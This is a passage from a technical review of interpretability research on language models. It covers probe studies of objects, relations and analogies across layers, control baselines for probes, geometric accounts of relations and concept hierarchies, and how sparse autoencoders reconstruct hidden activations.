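If only the top row existed, the last word would be enough to tell the valid sentence ("chicken") from the invalid one ("egg"). The other rows remove this cue, because each of the four words comes last once in each column. They also remove any cue that depends on only one half of the sentence, since both columns contain the same four first halves and the same four second halves.

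A probe can't separate the valid versions from the invalid ones even by adding up evidence from the two halves. If its score were one number for the first half plus another for the second, the scores of the four valid versions would have the same sum as those of the four invalid ones, so no threshold could separate them all. The activation must contain something that depends on both halves together, such as whether the two pairs run in the same direction. Since the probe is linear, the model's layers have to compute that comparison.

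Bogdan found that a probe reading the activation at the fourth word was most accurate at around layer 12 for the easy versions and similarly late for the hard ones, slightly later than for relations. When the probe read the activation at the second word of the same sentences, where only the first pair is available, accuracy peaked at around layer 10. The peaks for relations and analogies are therefore much closer together than those for objects and relations, and the ranges for relations and analogies overlap in layers 10–12.

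### Buried text and larger models

In another experiment, Bogdan added about 100 words of unrelated filler after the target text and read the activation at the last word of the filler. The probes still recovered object properties, relations and the validity of analogies well above chance, but they worked best in deeper layers than they had without the filler. Filler placed before the target made almost no difference.

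So later layers carry narrow facts about much earlier words as well as broad summaries. This also makes the order of the three levels harder to interpret, because the best layer depends on how far back the relevant words are. An object's name is right where the probe reads it, while a relation requires information from one earlier word and an analogy from three. The order could partly reflect the number of layers attention needs to gather that information, even if later layers are no more abstract.

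The order is also less clear in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. The three relation tests and the hard analogy test all showed two peaks, one in layers 12–16 and one in layers 25–33. The peaks were clearest in what the attention and feed-forward parts add to the residual stream. The later peak falls at 31–41% of total depth, close to the relation peak in the small model (29–43%), but the small model has no counterpart to the earlier peak. Relations and analogies share both peaks, so the results from this model give little support for placing analogies after relations.

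Bogdan noticed that buried text became more readable during the dip, and offers two speculative explanations. The model may build a local and a global hierarchy in parallel, or it may use global information to revise the local representations from the first peak. The double peak also appeared in Qwen-2.5-72B, another 80-layer model, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion parameters, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Size alone therefore doesn't produce two peaks, but the tests don't show whether the mixture-of-experts architecture prevents them.

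The small datasets are another reason for caution. With 60 word pairs, a single pair changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, enough to move a shallow peak by a layer or two. Bogdan used each pair in both orders ("church" and "organ", then "organ" and "church") but doesn't report keeping the two orders in the same fold. If they were in different folds, the probe could have memorised pairs from training instead of detecting whether the words were related. The object and scene ratings came from a private dataset, and Bogdan had not released the code at the time of the LessWrong post, so nobody else could rerun the whole study.

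### Control tasks and untrained networks

Bogdan reports neither of the two standard controls for probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced one of them to measure how much a probe can simply memorise. A probe for parts of speech might learn that "walk" is a verb without using any grammatical information in the activation. To make the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

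$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On activations from ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored about the same on the real task (97.3%) but memorised 92.8% of the random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

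Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Accuracy on the real task was slightly higher at ELMo's first layer than at its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher at the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with both the real task and the control task. An early peak in accuracy might therefore mean only that words are easier to identify from early layers.

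This worry applies to tests in which words recur, but not to Bogdan's object test, where memorised labels wouldn't help because no object appears in both training and test folds.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for removing context and ambiguity, which makes a lookup table the best possible solution and leaves a task that hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so it isn't a pure measure of the probe's capacity.

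The other standard control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a significance test. (The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using the standard analysis of the time, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions.) With $B$ random networks, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

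The researchers used 100 random networks, so the lowest possible value was about 0.01. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of a trained BERT, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

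The same paper tested probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. In a small Pythia model, probes on the input embeddings alone reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Probes on the last layer still reached about 0.38 when the embeddings were kept and all later layers were randomised. The trained layers did better than the random ones, but most of the score came from the embeddings.

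This version of the baseline would be the most useful for Bogdan's object properties, because it would separate what the layers add from what the word vectors already contain. The relation and analogy tests need a baseline too, because a random network might also mix two words in a way that lets a probe read some relations.

### Other relations, other depths

Later studies found relations at quite different depths. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) probed the activations of names for facts such as a person's birthplace or occupation, using different people for training and testing. In Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, the probes ranked the right answer first in 53–55% of cases at the best layer, compared with 14–18% for always giving the most common answer. They worked best about 75% of the way through all three models, much deeper than the peak Bogdan found for relations.

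However, Bogdan's texts contained both related words, while here the model had to supply the birthplace from memory, so there may be no single depth for relations in general.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found no distinct relation layers. They took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, a dictionary that links words by meaning: synonyms, antonyms, more general terms and more specific terms. They added 1,000 unrelated pairs as a fifth class. No word appeared in both training and test pairs, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing individual words. In Llama 3.1 8B, peak accuracy ranged from 74% for synonyms to 98% for antonyms, compared with 20% for random guessing.

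Accuracy changed little with depth. For synonyms in Llama it averaged 72% over all layers, only two points below the peak, and the peaks of different relations came in no consistent order. Diera and Scherp conclude that the signal is spread out but concentrated in the middle layers, partly on the basis of a centre of mass, the average layer number weighted by accuracy:

$$\text{centre of mass} = \frac{\sum_l l\, a_l}{\sum_l a_l}.$$

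If accuracy $a_l$ is the same at every layer $l$, this average falls exactly in the middle, so a value near the middle is weak evidence that the middle layers are special.

The flatness may come from how Diera and Scherp read the activations. They averaged over all the tokens in a sentence, so both words contribute from the start. Bogdan read the activation at the second word, which contains no information about the first word until attention brings it in. Running both readouts on the same word pairs would show how much the order Bogdan found depends on this choice.

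Diera and Scherp also tested whether the probes had learned the direction of a relation by reversing the word order, so that a pair such as "dog" and "animal" changed from one hierarchical relation to its opposite. For pairs that originally went from a general term to a more specific one, accuracy in Llama fell from 89% to 65%. For pairs that originally went the other way, it fell only from 88% to 81%. A probe can therefore do well on a relation while relying partly on something other than its direction. Bogdan's hard analogies are meant to block this kind of shortcut.

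The part of the layer that researchers probe also matters. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compared probes on Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models across 24 text tasks. On 21 of them, probes on the normalised vector entering the feed-forward network at 60% of the depth beat probes on the final residual stream, the usual choice. The tasks don't separate objects from relations, but the results show that the best layer depends on the readout.

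In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) had models complete analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", rather than only asking whether a sentence is valid. They excluded any analogy for which the model lacked the facts, and any that it could still complete when the second term or the whole first pair was removed. Much of their evidence comes from Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a different prompt and has the model describe it in words.

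In Qwen2.5-14B, facts about the individual entities stayed readable into the mid-upper layers whether or not the model answered correctly. The relation was readable much less often when the model answered wrongly. At the second term, "Jane Austen" in the example, the readability of facts and of the relation changed similarly across the layers, so there was no clear step from objects to relations.

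Blocking the final token's attention to the second or third term in the mid-upper layers also lowered accuracy, so the model uses those positions to answer. In a separate test with short stories, linear probes got better toward the middle layers at distinguishing analogous stories from ones that merely shared vocabulary. That fits Bogdan's finding that analogies become readable partway through the network, although it doesn't show that they become readable after relations do.

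## The geometric form of relations and analogies

A probe can detect that "France" and "Paris" are related without showing how the model computes one from the other. The model could add the same vector for every country, apply a more complicated map, or look up each fact separately. Only the first is as simple as the ambitious claim suggests.

Researchers have tested five forms. In the table, $s$ is the vector for the subject (France) and $o$ the vector for the object (Paris).

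| Form | Formula | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant offset | $o \approx s + b$ | Add one pair's offset to a new subject and see whether the right object is nearest |
| Affine map | $o \approx Ws + b$ | Apply the map to new subjects and compare the results with the model's own answers |
| Perpendicular refinement | $(v_{\text{bird}} - v_{\text{animal}}) \cdot v_{\text{animal}} \approx 0$ | Compare true parent categories with wrong ones, and trained vectors with random ones |
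| Half-spaces | $v \cdot d_m \ge \tau_m$ for every attribute $m$ of the concept | Predict which objects have which attributes, and which concepts include others |
| Shared arrangement | Steps within domain A resemble one another in the same pattern as steps within domain B | Correlate the two patterns and compare with shuffled pairings |

### Constant offsets

If the vector from a country to its capital is the same for every country, then Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern form a parallelogram, as "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" roughly do in older word vectors. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma-2-2b, a small open model, for such shapes, which they call crystals. They computed the difference between every pair of vectors and used k-means to group similar differences. Two differences in the same group form opposite sides of a parallelogram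 if they have the same length and direction, or of a trapezoid if they share only a direction.

The researchers first searched the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders and found mostly noise. They then turned to the model's early activations for word pairs with known relations, but the parallelograms were still poor. One reason was that the differences between paired words varied mainly along an axis that tracked the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. "Switzerland", for example, is much longer than the other three words in its analogy.

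To remove such distractions, they used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds a projection that makes variation between labelled groups large relative to variation within them. This made both the groups and the parallelograms much tighter.

This improvement is weak evidence, because LDA uses the relation labels to find a projection that makes differences with the same label alike, which is the property being tested. If there are fewer labelled differences than dimensions, some projection will nearly always make all the differences with the same label coincide exactly, even if the labels are random. A fair test would fit the projection to some word pairs and look for parallelograms among others, but Li and colleagues report no such test. The result also concerns activations, so it doesn't show that the sparse dictionary contains crystals.

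Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, avoid this circularity by taking the projection from the model's own weights. Their earlier work had identified attention heads in Llama-2-7b that copy a word's meaning and others that copy its exact tokens. A head reads from an activation through a matrix $V$ and writes to the residual stream through a matrix $O$, so the product $OV$ determines what information the head passes on. The researchers added up these products for the top 80 meaning-copying heads:

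$$L = \sum_{h} O_h V_h.$$

They then ran phrases such as "She travelled to Athens" through the model, took the activation $x$ at the last token of each, and tested whether

$$L x_{\text{Athens}} - L x_{\text{Greece}} + L x_{\text{China}}$$

was closer to $L x_{\text{Beijing}}$ than to the transformed activation of any other word in the task.

Accuracy rose from 47% on raw activations to 80% after the transformation. For capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model's own answers after five examples. The researchers chose the heads for their role in copying, so the gain doesn't come from fitting the projection to the analogies. The task is easier than searching a whole vocabulary, but the three input words remained possible answers, and many of the errors were one of those words.

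The token-copying heads gave a different transformation, which worked better for changes in spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Either transformation could make nouns plural, but only the one from the token-copying heads could make verbs plural. Whether a relation has a constant offset therefore depends on which part of the activation one examines.

With 80 heads, the transformation $L$ uses all 4,096 dimensions of the activation, but accuracy held up when the researchers kept only the strongest 256. These relations therefore need far fewer dimensions than the activation has, though still far more than a few readable coordinates.

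Some relations can't have a constant offset. Applying "opposite" twice leads back to the starting word, so $2b = 0$ and the offset $b$ must be zero. And if adding the same offset to "snake" and "spoon" gives the letter S, the two words must be at the same point. When many subjects share an object like this, a projection can map them to the same point, but only by removing everything that distinguishes them. Feucht and colleagues found low accuracy for opposites and for several tasks where many subjects share an object.

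### Affine maps

An affine map, $o \approx Ws + b$, can send many subjects to the same object because the matrix $W$ can discard information. A constant offset is the special case where $W$ is the identity matrix. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested affine maps on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

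They didn't train the maps. Let $F$ be everything the model computes between the subject's activation at some middle layer and the final activation, from which it predicts the object. Near an example subject $s_0$, calculus gives the approximation

$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J(s - s_0),$$

where the matrix $J$, the Jacobian, records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Averaging this approximation over eight examples gives $W$ and $b$. The researchers also had to multiply $W$ by a constant, because the model rescales its vectors along the way and the derivatives understate the change.

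A map's faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which it predicts the same next token as the full model. Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. Constant offsets and a linear regression trained on eight examples did worse. The maps also did worse when the researchers applied them to the input embeddings, so the early layers must first add information about the subject. No method exceeded 6% for the relation between a company and its chief executive. GPT-J still named the right person for 69 companies, so it must retrieve those names in some other way.

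Hernandez and colleagues also inverted the maps to calculate how to edit a subject's activation so that the model would give a different object. With settings chosen to make the edits work best, their success correlated at 0.84 with faithfulness across relations. The maps therefore capture something that influences the output, but later studies raise doubts about whether what they capture is a relation.

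In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The three maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were interchangeable, with around 65% accuracy in any combination. Maps whose answers were countries also worked on one another's subjects. Christ and colleagues conclude that such a map extracts a broad property, such as gender or country, rather than the specific relation.

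They also compressed the maps. The 47 matrices contain about 788 million numbers when stored separately. A shared structure with fewer than a million numbers gave more accurate answers, but the comparison favours it because the researchers trained it on the correct answers, while each original map came from eight examples. On new subjects in a larger set of 79 relations, the compact version averaged 42% accuracy, compared with 30% for always giving the most common answer. It could produce a map for an unseen relation only if the training set contained a very similar one. The exception was arithmetic, where it averaged 96% on unseen relations such as adding a particular number.

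*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) predicts how well a map will work without using the relation. In OLMo-3-7B, the maps' faithfulness ranged from 7.5% for a person's father to 87.5% for a country's capital. To predict it, the researchers gave the model a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", and averaged Jacobians over other entities of the same type. They used this average to read out the words the model was ready to produce about France, then checked how highly the readout ranked the model's answer to the relation.

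Across 28 relations, the ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. Capitals may therefore be easy to decode because a country's activation already makes its capital prominent, rather than because "capital of" is an especially linear operation. The exceptions fit this explanation fairly well. Maps for the gender of a name did better than predicted, since there are only two possible answers. Maps for a person's parents did worse, since there are hundreds of possible answers and the correct one is different for nearly every person.

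Faithfulness can also be misleadingly high, because it counts only the first token of the answer. When asked where someone had studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that always produced that word would score 59% without distinguishing one university from another.

This kind of affine map is more like a probe than a step between two concepts, because it reads out an attribute that the early layers have already added to the subject's activation. That supports the linear representation hypothesis for prominent attributes, but it doesn't show whether the subject and object occupy matching positions in a larger structure.

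### Categories and hierarchy

A general concept and a specific one, such as "animal" and "bird", might have a geometric relation of their own. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, propose one for the vectors that a model uses to score possible next tokens. They first whiten these vectors, which means shifting and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction:

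$$\tilde v = \Sigma^{-1/2}(v - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average token vector and $\Sigma$ records how the vectors vary around it.

A property such as "is an animal" then has a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. Kinds of animal become the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat faces, so four kinds, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, form a tetrahedron.

The rule for hierarchy comes from an argument about steering. Changing a bird into a fish should change what kind of animal the text is about but not the probability that it is about an animal. So the vector for "bird" should be the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part. For example:

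$$\text{animal} = (1, 0, 0), \qquad \text{bird} = (1, 1, 0), \qquad \text{fish} = (1, 0, 1).$$

The step from bird to fish is $(0, -1, 1)$, which is perpendicular to the animal vector. Park and colleagues tested more than 900 concepts from WordNet and report that Gemma and Llama 3 follow the predicted pattern.

In 2025, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objected that both findings are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. Four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, which four random points in thousands of dimensions almost never do. Golechha and colleagues showed that groups of random, unrelated words form the same shapes as animal categories, and found the same geometry in the token vectors of an untrained model after whitening.

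The perpendicularity result can arise almost as easily. Suppose every word has a vector of length one, all the vectors are perpendicular, and a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. (Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.) Nothing in this arrangement places animals near one another. Let "animal" contain 100 words and "bird" 20 of those 100. Then

$$v_{\text{animal}} \cdot v_{\text{animal}} = \tfrac{1}{100}, \qquad v_{\text{bird}} \cdot v_{\text{animal}} = \tfrac{1}{100},$$

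so the difference between the two vectors is exactly perpendicular to $v_{\text{animal}}$. The result follows from the overlap between the word lists. (Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate than a plain average, but it also builds a category's vector from the words that belong to it.)

Replacing the true parent with a wrong one doesn't solve this problem. If the wrong parent in the same example is a category of 100 words that includes no birds, its dot product with "bird" is zero, and the cosine in the perpendicularity test falls from 0 to about −0.41. The test would therefore distinguish true parents from wrong ones even with meaningless vectors.

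Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, ran the wrong-parent comparison on Gemma 2B and saw such a shift. They also ran a more informative test. They assumed that two words occur together more often the closer they are in WordNet's hierarchy, and confirmed this in real text. From this assumption they derived the principal components expected for 15 words that form a regular tree. One component should depend only on a word's level in the tree. The next should separate the broadest branches, such as plants from animals, and later ones should separate finer branches, such as birds from fish.

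Across many such trees, the leading components of Gemma's token vectors matched the predicted ones much better than they did after the researchers shuffled the words. Equally spaced random vectors would not show this difference, because shuffling their labels has no systematic effect. So the hierarchy is real, but the closeness of related words is better evidence for it than the perpendicularity of categories.

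Nava and Wyart's model of co-occurrence doesn't involve steering but also gives nearly perpendicular refinements, so Park and colleagues' argument about steering is not needed to explain the pattern. Both studies examined the vectors for output tokens, so they don't show that hidden layers have the same geometry.

### Concepts as regions

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* treats concepts as regions instead of vectors. In this account, which Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, tested on last-layer activations, each attribute has a direction $d_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$. An object has the attribute if its activation $v$ lies on the far side of a flat boundary:

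$$v \cdot d_m \ge \tau_m.$$

Each attribute corresponds to a half-space, which is everything on one side of a hyperplane, and a concept is the region where the half-spaces for all its attributes overlap. If "bird" required only flying and "predator" only hunting, "bird of prey" would be the overlap of those two half-spaces. Adding attributes makes the region smaller, so a specific concept's region lies inside that of a more general one.

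Concepts ordered in this way form a lattice, meaning any two have a most general concept that falls under both (their meet) and a most specific concept that covers both (their join). Xiong proves that thresholded attributes always produce a lattice. But any table of objects and attributes produces one, even if it is filled in at random, so the evidence has to come from how well the directions predict real attributes and categories.

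Xiong used GPT-4o to choose attributes for animals, plants, food, events and cognition and to label which objects had each attribute. Xiong then used LDA to find a direction for each attribute. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, these directions identified the attributes with F1 scores of 70 to 83%, compared with 45 to 50% for random directions. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found.) Scores for predicting which concepts fall under others ranged from 57 to 77%. Scores were generally higher for the physical domains than for the abstract ones.

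The attribute scores are good evidence that this information can be read linearly from the activations. The evidence for meets and joins is less convincing. Xiong's graded formula for the meet takes the smaller of the two concepts' values on each attribute. For "bird" (flies 1, hunts 0) and "predator" (flies 0, hunts 1), this gives an animal that neither flies nor hunts, but by definition the meet should do both. The formulas for meet and join seem to be swapped. The words listed for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" are also odd, since they include "pony", "stallion" and "mare", none of which is a zebra.

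### A shared arrangement without a shared direction

An analogy between two domains might not depend on any direct link between their concepts. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues test whether two domains have matching internal arrangements. For example, suppose the words for states of water form a figure in the first two coordinates of a space, and temperatures form an identical figure in the third and fourth. Any vector from one water word to another is perpendicular to any vector from one temperature to another, so the domains share no direction, but a single rotation maps one figure onto the other.

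Their main experiment compared 18 words for water with Celsius temperatures in Gemma-2-2b.

1. They made a steering vector for each concept from 72 prompts, each with one continuation that expressed the concept and one that didn't. The vector is the average activation on the first kind minus the average on the second, scaled to length one. The water texts contained no numerical temperatures, and the temperature texts contained no water words.
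2. They gave each water word a nominal temperature and computed "moves", the differences between two concepts in the same domain. The move from icy water to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 to 100 °C. There were 49 such moves in each domain, all from colder to warmer.
3. Within each domain, they measured the cosine distance between every two moves, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. This gives one table of 1,176 distances for water and another for Celsius.
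4. They compared the tables with Spearman's rank correlation, which is high if the pairs of moves that are most alike in one domain are also most alike in the other.
5. They shuffled which word had which temperature 5,000 times and repeated the comparison. The resulting correlations form the permutation null.

The real correlation at layer 10 was 0.62. The shuffled correlations averaged 0.31, and only 5% exceeded 0.41. Their average is above zero because two moves that share a starting point tend to be alike whatever the labels are. For example, if the concept vectors were all perpendicular, the moves from ice to slush and from ice to steam would still have a cosine of 0.5. So only the gap between 0.62 and 0.31 is evidence for the analogy.

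Corresponding moves in the two domains had a mean cosine of only 0.07, so a step towards warmer water was barely aligned with the matching step in Celsius. Even within one domain, the moves were only weakly aligned, with mean cosines of 0.16 for water and 0.24 for Celsius, so a test for constant offsets would have found very little.

The shuffles rule out an accidental match, but the two tables could agree only because both lists are ordered. The Celsius texts differ only in the number, as in "The thermometer reads about 20 °C". If the model arranges numbers in order along one curve and water words from cold to hot along another, the tables would agree even if nothing connected the domains. Shuffling destroys the order, so the real tables would agree better than the shuffled ones under either explanation. Comparing the water words with an unrelated ordered list, such as ages from 1 to 100,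 would show whether the agreement is specific to temperature.

### Metaphors and professions

Cowley and colleagues then tested three metaphors and an analogy between professions. They used only texts that used each word literally, so "attack" always meant an armed attack, never criticism.

| Analogy | Example of a matching pair | Result in Gemma-2-2b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance is size | tiny, negligible | Above the null at all 4 layers tested |
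| Argument is war | surrender, concede | Above the null at all 4 layers |
| Ideas are food | digest, comprehend | Above the null at all 4 layers, but fragile |
| Professions | patient, client | 2 of 10 pairs of professions above the null |

The size metaphor has the same problem as temperature, since it compares two ordered scales. The war metaphor avoids this problem because attacking, surrendering, weapons and ceasefires don't form a single scale. It also passed at every layer tested in two 32-billion-parameter models, OLMo-3.1 and Qwen3, and it still passed in Gemma after the 30% of pairs with the least effective steering vectors were removed. This makes it the study's strongest evidence for a shared arrangement.

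Even this result depends on how one compares the domains. When the researchers compared the concept vectors themselves instead of the moves, the war metaphor failed at every layer in Gemma and OLMo, and at two of four in Qwen. They argue that subtraction removes meaning irrelevant to the analogy. But the distances between moves follow entirely from the similarities between the original vectors, so the table of moves contains no extra information and only weights the same similarities differently.

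The evidence for the food metaphor is weaker. In Gemma at layer 10, the result stopped being significant once the researchers removed a single pair, "swallow" and "accept", whose steering vectors didn't work. The metaphor passed at only two of four layers in OLMo and three of four in Qwen.

For the metaphors, corresponding moves had mean cosines between 0.07 and 0.25. These values are small, but all of them exceeded the 95th percentile for shuffled pairings, so the metaphors have a weak shared direction as well as a shared arrangement.

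The professions were the clearest failure. The researchers filled six roles, such as practitioner, recipient and venue, for medicine, law, dentistry, real estate and teaching. At layer 10, the correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.92, but the shuffled correlations were high too. Only two of the ten pairs passed, medicine with dentistry and law with teaching, and only the first would still pass after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

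Cowley and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because the professions are too close together, so other similarities obscure the analogy. The failures may also reflect a lack of data, as each comparison has only six roles. The method does succeed for medicine and dentistry, but their moves are also the most closely aligned of any pair, with a mean cosine of 0.55, presumably because a dentist is much like a doctor. Their success is therefore poor evidence for arrangement without a shared direction.

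The researchers acknowledge that none of these experiments shows that the model uses the matching arrangements. They suggest looking for a mechanism like the one Gurnee and colleagues found in the line-breaking task, where attention heads align two separate curves before comparing them.

### What a sparse dictionary misses

A shared arrangement is hard to find with the usual tools. Cowley and colleagues ran the texts for water and temperature through a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features and listed the 20 features that responded most strongly to each concept. "Boiling water" and "100 °C" had no listed features in common, nor did "steam" and "105 °C". On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.016 for matching concepts, barely more than the 0.012 for mismatched ones.

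The features that did overlap were too general to explain the analogy. Ice, hail, snow, frost and sleet each shared a winter weather and clothing feature with their temperatures. Six of the seven phrases from "icy water" to "boiling water" shared a feature for temperature measurements. A feature like that connects water with temperature, but it can't match boiling water to 100 °C and icy water to 1 °C.

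So the arrangement of two domains can reflect an analogy even if the matching concepts share no strong sparse component. A shared component might still exist in a larger dictionary or rank below the top 20.

The missing overlap isn't evidence against sparse codes in general. If hot water shares some features with warm water, and 100 °C shares different ones with 90 °C, the overlaps within each domain can produce the same pattern of distances. But a list of the features active on "boiling water" would not reveal the connection to 100 °C, even if every feature had a perfect label. Finding it would require comparing the overlaps within one domain with those within the other.

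## Sparse dictionaries fitted to hidden layers

The dictionary in which "boiling water" and "100 °C" shared no listed features came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE's output depends partly on the activations and partly on choices the analyst makes before training.

### From an activation to a code and back

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a code $z$, a much longer list with one number per feature:

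$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by its number and adds up the results:

$$\hat x = \sum_i z_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training adjusts both parts to bring $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping the code sparse.

Suppose a dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder computes the dot product of a two-dimensional activation with each direction and keeps only the largest. For the activation (2, 2.5), the dot products are 2, 2.5 and 3.2, so the code is (0, 0, 3.2). The decoder returns 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.92, 2.56). The squared error is 0.01, about 0.1% of the activation's squared length. For the activation (3, 1.2), the nearest direction is (1, 0), so the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the squared error is 14% of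 the squared length.

Older SAEs use an L1 penalty to keep the code sparse. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes two newer methods: JumpReLU, which zeroes any value below a threshold learned for each feature, and TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest values. In that paper's SAEs, hundreds of features are active out of tens or hundreds of thousands. TopK sets the sparsity more directly than a penalty does. With $k = 64$, at most 64 features are active on any token, even if the input is random numbers, so the sparsity is not evidence about the model.

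### What would be evidence

An SAE gives better evidence of sparse structure if it reconstructs hidden activations more accurately than the same method reconstructs random data at equal sparsity. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. One with 32,768 features, 64 of them active at a time, explained 85% of the variance. On pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, the best 64 of 32,768 random directions would explain about 16%.

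That comparison is too easy because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and an SAE can exploit this even without sparse structure. A fair baseline would be a separate SAE trained on random data with the same mean and covariance, but Bhalla and colleagues report none. They found that raising $k$ from 64 to 256 in a TopK SAE increased the variance explained by only one percentage point. A few more features of this kind therefore cannot easily account for most of the missing 15%.

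The second kind of evidence is preserved behaviour. Researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the predictions worsen. The share of variance a reconstruction retains is an imperfect guide to the result. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gradually degraded the activations of the vision model DINOv3, and found that image classification barely worsened until 20% of the variance was gone, while depth estimation could lose only about 10%. Even perfectly preserved behaviour would show only that the code keeps the information the model needs, because the later layers might not use the features individually.

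In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) also argue on theoretical grounds that a sparse dictionary can be more than a convenient description. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ items from a dictionary, and that the items occur in all combinations. They prove that no other well-spread dictionary can represent the activations using fewer items for each, and that any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least $2K$. As an example, they describe someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents a single word for the pair. This saves a word when both are present, but describing a tree on its own then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk".

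The theory predicts that small SAEs find the most common items and that larger ones find those and rarer ones too. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In their smallest SAEs, which had roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

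Many features therefore do not depend on the particular dictionary size or training text. But the matches could come from topics common to all the collections, and the guarantee holds only if the analyst sets the sparsity close to the true $K$. The guarantee also has not been tested on the hidden layers of models that generate text.

### How the features are arranged

Li and colleagues found mostly noise when they searched for parallelograms among SAE features, but they had more success at larger scales. They used an SAE with 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, ran 50,000 documents through the model, and recorded which features were active within the same block of 256 tokens. They then grouped the features by how often they occurred together, without using their directions. When they made two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English. When they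 made three, the English group split roughly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

These groups, which the researchers call lobes, also occupy different regions of activation space. Groups based on feature direction alone matched the lobes better than shuffled groups did, by 954 standard deviations. A classifier also predicted a feature's lobe from its direction, beating the same classifier on random directions by 74 standard deviations. These numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the arrangement is.

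Part of the arrangement may come from the SAE's design. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that the overlap between two directions matters only when both features are active. They define the interference between features $i$ and $j$ as

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j) \times P(\text{both active}) \times \text{average of } z_i z_j \text{ when both are active}.$$

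In the small dictionary above, (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.8. This overlap does no harm if the two directions are never active together. But both are active in (1.2, 2.6), which is 1 × (0, 1) plus 2 × (0.6, 0.8). An encoder that takes dot products with the same directions computes 2.6 and 2.8 instead of 1 and 2, and the decoder returns (1.68, 4.84). One solution is to make the directions perpendicular. Another is to give the encoder its own vectors, (−1.33, 1) and (1.67, 0), which produce 1 and 2 without changing the decoder's directions.

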